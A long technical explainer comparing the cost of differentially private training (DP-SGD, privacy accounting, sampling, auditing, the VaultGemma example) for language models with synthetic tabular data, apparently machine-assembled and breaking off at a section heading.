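# What differentially private training costs large language models, compared with synthetic tabular data

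## What epsilon promises and how DP-SGD delivers it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can change an algorithm's output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. Statistical offices use it to publish tables about people, as the US Census Bureau did with its 2020 census, and machine-learning researchers use it to train neural networks on personal data. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets how strict the limit is. A smaller ε means more privacy, but also more random noise and a less useful result. Researchers have measured that loss closely for synthetic tables, which are artificial rows that imitate the statistics of real ones, but less so for language models, which are much larger.

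Such a limit is useful for language models because they sometimes memorise passages of their training data well enough to reproduce them. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reported names, phone numbers and addresses in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including contact details of 16 private individuals. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training corpus. They prompted models from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded each item in the original document. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly and the 160-million-parameter model 2.7%. The larger model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but under 5%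 of the phone numbers. Model size is one of several factors in memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) also lists duplicated text, rare or unique sequences and longer prompts.

Some of this leakage may not be memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, note that a prompt containing someone's name and employer often gives away most of the email address, so a model can complete it by pattern alone. Across 32 languages, they measured how much of each target the prompt already contained. The largest model they tested recovered about 1% of email addresses, and in those cases the prompt contained 90% of the target on average. When it contained less than half, recovery fell to nearly zero. Subramani and colleagues did not control for this, so the 13.6% figure probably overestimates pure memorisation. But cues cannot explain all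 leakage. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an empty email header. The replies contained on average 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without cues, on other models and another corpus, and found very little leakage. The rate evidently varies a great deal with the data and the test, so it is hard for anyone training a model to know in advance what will leak. Training with DP puts a bound on the worst case.

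### The definition

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When M is a training procedure, its output is the trained model. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, an event that has a 1% chance without your record, such as the model printing a particular sentence, has at most a 2.7% chance with it, because e is about 2.7. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so your record cannot make an event much less likely either.

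The small term δ (delta) allows for failure. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes it as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, such as exposing the whole dataset. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, the definition can be met by an algorithm that clearly isn't private, such as one that publishes a randomly chosen record half of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Changing any single record alters that algorithm's output with probability only 1/(2n), so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n). When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" DP. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, whose tails fall off too fast for pure DP, so its guarantees always include a nonzero δ.

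Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one protected unit, but papers define "differ" in different ways. Under the add-remove relation, one dataset has an extra record. Under the replace-one relation, both datasets have the same size and one record is different. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a pure add-remove guarantee of ε can weaken to as much as 2ε under replace-one. Two papers that report "ε = 8" are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same relation.

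The choice of privacy unit matters more. The unit can be a text sequence, a document, or everything one person contributed. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that a per-person guarantee is often infeasible for text from the open internet, because facts about one individual appear in many documents. A per-document guarantee limits only the risk to each document.

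DP allows an analysis to reveal facts about people in general. In Vadhan's example, a study links smoking to lung cancer. Anyone who knows that you smoke can then infer something about your health, even if you did not take part in the study. DP is designed to permit such inferences, because no useful analysis would be possible without them.

Finally, the guarantee survives post-processing, which means that anything computed from M's output without going back to the data satisfies the same (ε, δ). This is true because any set of final results corresponds to some set of outputs of M, and the definition already covers every such set. *CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) relies on this property for tables. It publishes a file of noisy counts once, and anyone may then generate synthetic rows from the file as often as they like without further privacy loss. Similarly, prompting a privately trained language model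 any number of times, or later tuning it on public text, cannot weaken the guarantee for the private data.

### From epsilon to attack odds

A factor of e^ε is easier to understand as a limit on membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attack's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Random guessing gives equal rates.

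Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derive the limit in a few lines. Applying the definition to the event "the attacker says member", and then to its opposite, gives

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ and FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With δ = 0 this is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The last column of the table comes directly from the two inequalities, for an attacker who wrongly identifies at most 1% of non-members as members.

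| ε | e^ε | Largest possible TPR − FPR | Largest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 | over 99.9% |

At ε = 0.2, an attacker can do hardly better than chance. At ε = 8, the bound on the attacker's success rules out almost nothing, but deep-learning researchers commonly treat any ε below 10 as acceptable. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attacker can reach the bound in some cases, so the formula can't be tightened in general.

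The bound for ε = 8 covers the worst case, assuming an extraordinary attacker and the worst algorithm with that ε. In Humphries and colleagues' proof, the attacker knows every training record except one and has two candidates for the missing one. A weaker attacker might know a pool of 2n people but not which half of them are in the data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that an algorithm can hold this attacker to a success rate of two in three without satisfying pure DP for any finite ε. A large ε is therefore compatible with good protection against realistic attacks, but does not prove it.

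Kulynych and colleagues keep the strong attacker and improve the arithmetic. A single pair (ε, δ) is a coarse summary of an algorithm. A full description is a curve f, where f(α) is the lowest false-negative rate (the share of members missed) that any membership attack can reach at false-positive rate α. They prove that one formula covers three further attacks:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

Under pure DP, the formula implies that an attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the baseline, which is the chance of success before seeing the output. This limit applies to re-identification (finding a description that fits only the target's record), attribute inference (guessing a missing field) and reconstruction (recovering the record exactly or nearly). Suppose an attacker wants the last seven digits of a phone number and considers all ten million endings equally likely. At ε = 8, the chance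 of success rises from one in ten million to at most 0.03%. If the attacker has already narrowed the list to a hundred numbers, the same ε gives no useful limit.

The curve also gives useful limits when e^ε is too large to do so. The Census Bureau's state-level release has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By the standard conversion, an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An analysis using Rényi DP, another way of measuring privacy loss, lowers this limit to 73 points, and the curve lowers it to 52. For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the curve limits the rise to less than 0.001 points, whereas multiplying the baseline by e^10.6, about 40,000, would give no limit. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a June 2026 interview with two of the paper's authors, gives an example with Gaussian noise in which the standard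 method puts the maximum risk at 99% and theirs puts it at 26%.

The better arithmetic allows a more accurate model under the same cap on risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, adding just enough noise to cap the worst-case rise in reconstruction risk at 15 points. Their analysis required less noise than the Rényi one, so accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. Still, a worst case of 52 points for the census is a weak guarantee, and the very small figure for the rare disease depends on the baseline being right. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could pick a baseline that makes the risk look smaller.

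Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker must recover a whole record, which holds many bits of information, while membership is a single bit. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tested reconstruction attacks on image classifiers, giving the attacker every intermediate update and every training image except the target. Their best attack began to work at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These thresholds may not hold for text, since a ten-digit phone number holds only about 33 bits, far fewer than an image. Hayes and colleagues also found that different DP-SGD settings with the same ε can lead to quite different rates of reconstruction.

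### When one person has many records

These odds concern a single record, and they stop applying when other records reveal the same information. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split datasets into members and non-members, so that the members resembled each other. Ordinary attacks then achieved perfect membership inference in some cases, even against models trained with DP. The attacks drew on many similar records, and DP limits only the effect of each individual record, so its guarantee still held.

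For a known number of related records the loss is easy to calculate. If one person contributes k records, an (ε, δ) guarantee per record gives that person

(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ).

The bound comes from removing the k records from the dataset one at a time. Each removal multiplies the probability by up to e^ε and also multiplies the δ terms accumulated so far, so δ grows exponentially with k. (Vadhan states the lemma with the slightly looser factor e^(kε), but the sum in the proof gives the version here.) If ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for a single record, a person with five records has ε = 10 and δ of about 0.00015. For a person with ten records, the formula gives a δ above 1, which is no guarantee. Vadhan puts the limit at about ln(1/δ)/ε records, or nine in this example.

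This problem does not arise in a table with one row per person. Nnona's method requires the data holder to declare the largest number of rows that any one person contributes, and multiplies ε by that number. In a text corpus, one person may write thousands of messages, and the same paragraph may appear many times. A guarantee per sequence is therefore weakest for duplicated passages, which are also among the most likely to be memorised.

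### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The gradient for a training example is the direction in parameter space in which the error on that example grows fastest. Training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced DP-SGD, which makes this process private by adding noise during training, where one example's influence is easy to cap. They rejected adding noise to the finished parameters because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift those parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

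Here is one DP-SGD step for a model with two parameters, currently at (1, 1). The dataset has 400 examples, the clipping norm C is 1, the noise multiplier σ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. Sample a batch. Each example enters independently with probability q = 0.01, so the expected batch size is 4. Suppose that exactly four enter.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each: (3, 4), (0.6, −0.8), (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4). Ordinary training needs only their average. Keeping them apart takes extra memory and computing time.
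3. Clip. Divide each gradient g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. The first has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The others have length 1 or less and stay as they are.
4. Sum the clipped gradients: (2.0, 0.4).
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC = 1 to each coordinate. If the draw is (−0.8, 1.2), the noisy sum is (1.2, 1.6).
6. Divide by the expected batch size: (0.3, 0.4).
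7. Update. Subtract 0.1 times this vector from the parameters, which gives (0.97, 0.96).

The third and fifth steps together provide the privacy. Without clipping, removing the first example would shift the sum by 5, and removing one with a larger gradient could shift it further. After clipping, removing any one example shifts the sum by at most 1, and noise of standard deviation 1 largely hides a shift of that size. Each training step adds a little to the privacy loss, and a procedure called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for the run from σ, q and the number of training steps. The last step in the list can use any update rule, including the Adam optimiser, because it is post-processing.

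The same example shows both ways DP-SGD harms learning, which *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) describes as bias and noise. Clipping causes the bias. The true average of the four gradients is (1.1, 0.9), but the clipped average is (0.5, 0.1), which is shorter and points in a different direction because the one example that pulled strongly upwards lost most of its weight. Repeating the step does not correct this. The noise adds variance. It turned (0.5, 0.1) into (0.3, 0.4) this time, and another draw would give a different result. Over many steps, the errors from noise partly cancel. Lowering C reduces the noise, whose size is σC, but clips more gradients.

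The noise's effect on learning depends on the batch size as well as on σ. The noise-batch ratio is the noise multiplier σ divided by the batch size, which gives the noise in the averaged gradient in units of the clipping norm. In the example it is 1/4 = 0.25, more than twice the second coordinate of the clipped average. With the same σ and a batch of 4,000, it would be 0.00025. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat σ as governing privacy and the noise-batch ratio as the better predictor of learning. They add that in most practical settings the privacy noise outweighs the ordinary randomness of picking a batch. Large batches are therefore the obvious remedy, but they require more computation and, because they raise the sampling rate, weaken privacy.

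### The question for language models

Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. DP-SGD can be applied at either stage.

For tables, a moderate ε can leave synthetic data nearly as useful as real data. Nnona released noisy counts from Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, at ε = 2, and trained classifiers on synthetic rows generated from them. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was within 0.02 of that of classifiers trained on a real sample of the same size. The loss is small partly because the whole privacy budget goes to a fixed set of counts. One person changes a count by at most 1, so modest noise only slightly distorts the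 count for a group of several hundred people.

In a language model, DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every step, rather than to a short list of counts, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For the two-parameter model above, it is about 1.4. For a model with 100 million parameters and the same σ, it is about 10,000, while the clipped gradients of a batch of 4,000 add up to a length of at most 4,000. This comparison may overstate the problem, since much of the noise could fall in directions that barely affect the model's predictions, and a pretrained model has less left to learn from the private data. The length of the noise alone therefore doesn't show whether an ε that does little harm to a table would also do little harm to a language model.

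## How the privacy cost of a whole training run is added up

Nnona's method for tables uses the private data once, whereas a DP-SGD run uses its data at every step. The ε that a developer reports for a trained model covers all the steps together. The privacy accountant computes this number rather than measuring it, as *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) points out. The result is often too high because the arithmetic is crude, or too low because the training code differs from the procedure that the arithmetic describes.

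### Composition

Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε values of the steps add up, and so do the δ values. This holds even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in training. One step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k steps can multiply it by at most e^(kε). The resulting bound is valid but very loose. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each, the total ε is 100, which guarantees practically no privacy.

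This is pessimistic because the privacy loss varies with the output. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with your record to its probability without it. ε is an upper bound on this loss, and only the most revealing outputs reach it. Some outputs make it look less likely that your record was present, so their loss is negative. Over many steps, the positive and negative losses partly cancel.

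Advanced composition takes advantage of this. For k steps that each satisfy pure DP with the same ε, the total is

ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1),

where δ covers the small chance that the losses fail to cancel. With 10,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is 5.3 + 1.0 = 6.3 instead of 100. The square-root term comes from random fluctuation and dominates when each step is very private. The other term comes from the average loss, which is slightly above zero and so builds up in proportion to k.

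With Gaussian noise, the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee grows exactly with the square root of the number of releases. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that E Gaussian releases with noise σ are equivalent, for privacy, to a single release with noise σ/√E. Four times as many releases therefore need twice the noise.

### Rényi DP and privacy loss distributions

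Advanced composition still starts from a worst-case ε for each step. Gaussian noise has no finite worst case, so the analyst has to cut off the extreme outputs at every step and pay for them in δ. Abadi and colleagues avoided this waste with the moments accountant, which they introduced together with DP-SGD. It keeps track of averages of the exponentiated privacy loss instead of its maximum. Rényi DP is the general form of this idea. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two distributions P and Q is

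D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

A larger α gives more weight to the most revealing outputs. If the divergence is at most ρ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the algorithm satisfies Rényi DP of order α with bound ρ. For a fixed α, the bounds for successive steps add up.

The cost of one Gaussian step takes two lines to derive. Set the clipping norm to 1 and take a record whose gradient has that length. With the record, the noisy sum along its gradient follows a normal distribution centred on 1. Without it, the centre is 0. The standard deviation is σ in both cases. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is e^((2x−1)/(2σ²)), and the average of its α-th power under Q is e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a cost of

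α / (2σ²)

per step, or αT/(2σ²) for T steps. To return to the usual form, an algorithm with Rényi cost ρ at order α satisfies

(ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-DP.

This is true for every α, so the accountant tries many values and keeps the smallest ε. For T Gaussian steps the best α gives

ε = T/(2σ²) + √(2T · ln(1/δ))/σ.

The conversion loses some precision. The most accurate accountants therefore keep the whole privacy loss distribution (PLD), which lists every possible loss with its probability. Because the losses of successive steps add, the accountant can combine the one-step distribution with itself T times on a computer. If L is the total loss, the δ that belongs to any ε is

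δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))],

so only outcomes with a loss above ε count towards δ.

The choice of accountant can change the reported ε a lot. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶. A Rényi accountant gives ε = 3.43 and a PLD accountant gives 1.96 for the same training run. Both are valid upper bounds. When two papers report different values of ε, part of the difference may come from their accountants.

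### Amplification by subsampling

The formulas so far assume that the record takes part in every step. In DP-SGD it enters each batch with probability q, the sampling rate, and a step without it reveals nothing about it. The attacker doesn't know which steps those are. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) gives the resulting rule for one step: sampling reduces ε to

ln(1 − q + q · e^ε).

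The rule averages two cases: with probability 1 − q, the output has the same distribution as if the record did not exist, and with probability q, its distribution differs by at most a factor of e^ε.

At q = 0.01, sampling reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.017, about a sixtieth, but reduces an ε of 8 only to 3.4. Sampling helps far more when each step already has enough noise to be fairly private. This is one reason lowering σ to improve a model can raise the total ε steeply.

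For a Gaussian step, an accountant can give a tighter bound than this rule. It compares a normal distribution centred on 0 with a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on 0 with weight 1 − q and the other centred on 1 with weight q. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) uses the Rényi divergence between the two, and PLD accountants compute the full distribution of the privacy loss.

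### A worked example: VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the first step. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The reported guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with one sequence as the privacy unit.

The table compares this with what the other methods would give if every sequence took part in every step.

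| Method | Sampling | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | None | about 1,500,000 |
| Rényi bound | None | about 136,000 |
| Exact Gaussian composition | None | about 135,700 |
| PLD accountant (reported) | Poisson | 2.0 |

Basic composition divides δ equally among the steps, which gives each step an ε of 14.8. The Rényi figure is the sum of 132,500 from T/(2σ²) and 3,500 from the square-root term. Exact arithmetic lowers that figure only slightly, and almost all of the reduction to 2.0 comes from sampling.

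Google does not state the number of sequences, so the sampling rate, q, can only be estimated. The training corpus has 13 trillion tokens, which at 1,024 tokens per sequence makes about 12.7 billion sequences and a q of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate, an average sequence is used in about four of the 100,000 steps, and about 1.7% of sequences are never used.

The simple amplification rule doesn't give a useful bound here. It reduces each step's ε from 14.8 to about 4.7, but these add up to 470,000, which is worse than the Rényi bound without sampling. The rule applies to the worst case at each step, which almost never happens. The next table shows the privacy loss from one VaultGemma step, again using the estimated q. The first column is what an attacker would see along the record's gradient after subtracting everyone else's contribution, in units of the clipping norm.

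| Noisy value | Privacy loss | Chance of at least this value if the record is in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 5 in 10 million |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4 in 100 billion |

A typical step adds almost no privacy loss. A loss of 2 from a single step requires a noise draw more than six standard deviations from its centre. Over four appearances, the chance of such a draw is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to the reported δ. So the reported ε of 2.0 is roughly the loss from one extremely revealing step, and the other 99,999 steps add little. This rough check on the accountant's result suggests that the estimate of q is about right.

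With 12.7 billion sequences, 1/n is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, so VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/n, although it should normally be far below. This probably matters little in practice, because with Gaussian noise, a somewhat larger ε comes with a much smaller δ, whereas an algorithm that publishes whole records at random has the same δ at every ε.

### Poisson sampling and shuffling

The calculation above assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record enters every batch independently with probability q. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order. Poisson batches vary in size, which causes problems for compilers and chips that need fixed shapes, and picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow. Developers have therefore often trained with shuffling but reported the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. Abadi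 and colleagues did this in the original DP-SGD paper, and said they did it to make the analysis easier.

Chua and colleagues showed that the difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. To compare them fairly, they used a third neighbour relation, "zero-out", which replaces a record with a blank whose gradient is zero and so keeps the size of the dataset fixed. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) treats zero-out as equivalent to add-remove for Poisson sampling, and Google used zero-out for VaultGemma. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps in one pass over the data, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling improves privacy very little in this case. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

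Their lower bound comes from a bad case in which the target's gradient is +1, every other gradient is −1, and each batch holds b records. Before noise is added, every batch without the target sums to exactly −b. The target's batch sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank has replaced the target. An attacker who knows b can look for the batch whose sum differs from −b and use the size of the difference to judge whether the target is there. The records in the other batches help the attacker locate the target's batch. They don't help under Poisson sampling, because each record is included in a batch independently of the others.

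Real gradients rarely help an attacker this much, but a DP guarantee has to cover the case where they do. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* describes tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem, so nobody knows the true ε of most shuffled runs. It isn't always worse than the Poisson figure, because shuffling can need less noise at large ε.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained with Poisson sampling and with shuffling, using a public dataset of about 46 million online advertisements and whether people clicked on them. With the same σ, the two methods performed about equally well. The exact amount of noise that shuffling needs for a given ε is unknown, so they also trained shuffled models with the least noise it could need. These models did worse than the Poisson-sampled ones at small ε and slightly better at large ε, and any further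 noise that the guarantee requires would lower their accuracy. The accuracy reported for a shuffled run can therefore be correct while the reported ε is too small.

### Sampling schemes that match the proofs

The repair that Google chose for VaultGemma comes from the same paper. In truncated Poisson sampling, the code draws a Poisson batch, drops surplus records at random if the batch exceeds a cap B, and fills smaller batches with blanks. Truncation changes the algorithm slightly, and Chua and colleagues pay for this by adding

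T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size > B]

to δ. For VaultGemma the cost is tiny. The chip and batch settings in Google's report imply a cap of 524,288 sequences. That is nearly nine standard deviations above the expected batch, so the extra δ is about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the total. Blanks make up less than 2% of each batch.

Smaller batches vary more in proportion to their size, so a safe cap on batch size wastes more computation. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, reduces this waste. When a batch is full, adding one record pushes out another, so the sum can change by two clipped gradients instead of one. Ganesh's method counts this double change only with the probability that a batch overflows, so the expected batch size can be closer to the cap. However, under the add-remove relation, the guarantee then depends on the size of the dataset. Ganesh advises against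 using the method with that relation when the same data also goes into other private analyses.

Poisson accounting also assumes that the batch sizes stay secret. This is reasonable when one company holds all the data, but if the gradients come from many phones, the server can count the messages. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) adds a random number of dummy records to each batch to hide the true count. This padding also solves the problem of full batches. For a given padded count, removing a person leaves one more dummy in the batch, so the sum changes by only one gradient. In the paper's tests of count masking, the extra privacy cost was under 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For a batch like VaultGemma's, that would be about 720 dummies among 518,000 sequences.

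Another approach changes how records are sampled. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the other records. The code is similar to that for shuffling and the models are about as accurate, but in practical settings the privacy is similar to that of Poisson sampling or better. Random allocation generalises this method by placing each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. Every record then appears equally often, whereas VaultGemma's sampling probably missed 1.7% of the sequences. For Gaussian noise, *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling in nearly all regimes, at the same noise and expected batch size. Batch sizes still vary a little,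 so large runs would need to cap them here too. Feldman and colleagues provide the only analysis of truncating batches under this scheme.

### A floor under the noise

Better accounting and sampling reduce the noise that a given ε requires, but not without limit. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that for one shuffled pass over the data with M updates, at least one of the following is true:

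σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or advantage ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The advantage is the attacker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). The theorem uses a geometric distance, which is the advantage divided by √2. For M = 100,000, the threshold for σ is about 0.21. Below it, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.46 with shuffling and at least 0.29 with Poisson sampling.

The proof uses a simple attack in which the attacker subtracts everyone else's gradients from each update and looks only at the largest of the M remaining values. If the target is absent, all M values are noise, and the largest is typically no more than about σ√(2 ln M). If the target is present, one value is higher by 1. When σ is below the threshold, noise alone is unlikely to reach 1. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the largest value exceeds 1 then identifies at least half of the members, with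 a false-positive rate of at most 8% for M = 100,000.

An ε of about 1 allows an advantage of 0.46, so for runs with noise below the threshold, the theorem only rules out an ε below about 1. Many developers accept a larger ε anyway. Near the threshold, the actual ε is much higher than this bound. For CIFAR-10 with 390 updates per pass, Ertan and van Dijk set σ at the threshold of 0.29 and calculated an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Exceeding the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. VaultGemma's σ is almost three times the threshold for 100,000 updates.

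They also argue that even noise at the threshold seriously reduces accuracy. With a batch size of 128, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes. For a 136-million-parameter model that sorts news articles by topic, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. However, these batches are very small for private training. The noise-batch ratio, which McKenna and colleagues found to be the better predictor of learning, was about 0.002 in the CIFAR-10 run. In VaultGemma's run it was about 0.000001, although σ was twice as high. The theorem sets a minimum σ, but a developer with enough data and computing power can still make the noise in the averaged gradient very small.

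Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker model rather than to DP-SGD itself. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of all the other gradients. Someone who downloads a finished model has none of this information. Even so, *Scalable DP-SGD* cites a 2024 result by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai showing that, with Poisson sampling, publishing only the final model does not in general guarantee a smaller ε. Proving a smaller ε would require further assumptions, for example about the shape of the loss function.

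### Auditing

An accountant gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound by attacking the model. The auditor prepares two sets of test records, known as canaries, plants one set in the training data and holds the other back. After training, the auditor tries to tell which canaries were in the data. The limit on membership inference, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

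If an attack flags 60% of the planted canaries and 5% of the others, ε is at least ln 12, or about 2.5. A careful auditor replaces both rates with confidence limits, as *SnapAudit* (2025) does in its version of the formula. An audited ε above the accountant's figure would reveal a mistake in the code or the proof. A low audited ε is only weak evidence that both are correct, since a better attack might give a higher value.

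Audits can come close to the accountant's figure when the auditor has the powers of the worst-case attacker. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) credits Milad Nasr and colleagues with the first tight audit of DP-SGD, in which the auditor had access to the inside of the training process. Early audits also required training the model many times, which is hardly possible for a large language model. More recent methods plant many independent canaries in a single run, so they need much less compute, but they usually detect far less privacy loss. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports single-run audits of an image classifier trained at ε = 8. Using random images as canaries gave an audited ε of 0.15 for a model trained from scratch and 0.48 for a fine-tuned one. Canaries optimised for auditing raised the estimates several times over.

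The gap between the audited value and the accountant's bound is just as wide for language models. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of Pythia-1b, a model with about one billion parameters, at ε = 5. The audited value was 0.086, under 2% of the accountant's bound, and varied little across four random seeds. Auditing language models is hard partly because nobody knows what the most revealing text would look like. In an earlier study, *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024), the canaries for Google's Gemma 2 were tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

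Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for better canaries. They asked a language model to write office emails but made its choice of words unusually random, which produced text that was strange but still learnable. They then fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a later Google model, on the Enron emails, with each canary planted once. They measured leakage by μ. Membership inference at a given μ is as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. At a μ of 1.35, an attacker can correctly identify 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members, and they treated anything above this as a concerning leak.

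The training used very little noise, σ = 1/256, so that the private model could match the non-private one. The accountant's bound on μ was about 13,000. Even under the more realistic assumption that a record takes part in five steps, the bound was 572, which corresponds to an ε above 160,000 and gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Yet the audit found only moderate leakage: some of the new canaries exceeded 1.35, and all of the older types stayed below it. When training stopped after half as many steps, this tiny amount of noise clearly reduced the leakage compared with clipping alone.

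The gap is partly an artefact, because with 3,000 canaries in each set the audit could not have measured a μ above 7.17. But the results were well below that limit, so either DP-SGD protects ordinary text from realistic attackers far better than its ε implies, or the attacks are still weak. The results from the older canaries at least partly support the second explanation, since an auditor who relied on them would have found no cause for concern at a noise level that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe.

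## Synthetic tables, where the trade-off is best measured

Accountants and audits cover only the privacy side of the trade-off. Researchers have measured the other side, utility, most thoroughly for synthetic tables. The most successful methods use marginals, which are tables of counts over one or a few columns, such as the number of people with each combination of education and income bracket. These methods add noise to a selection of these counts and then generate artificial rows that match the noisy counts as closely as possible.

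One such method, MST (Maximum Spanning Tree), won the synthetic data challenge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 2018. According to *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), MST privately estimates how strongly each pair of columns is related, then keeps the most strongly related pairs that connect all the columns without forming a loop. For a table with 15 columns, it keeps 14 of the 105 possible pairs. MST measures the marginals of those pairs with noise and builds the synthetic table from them.

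### How AIM builds a table

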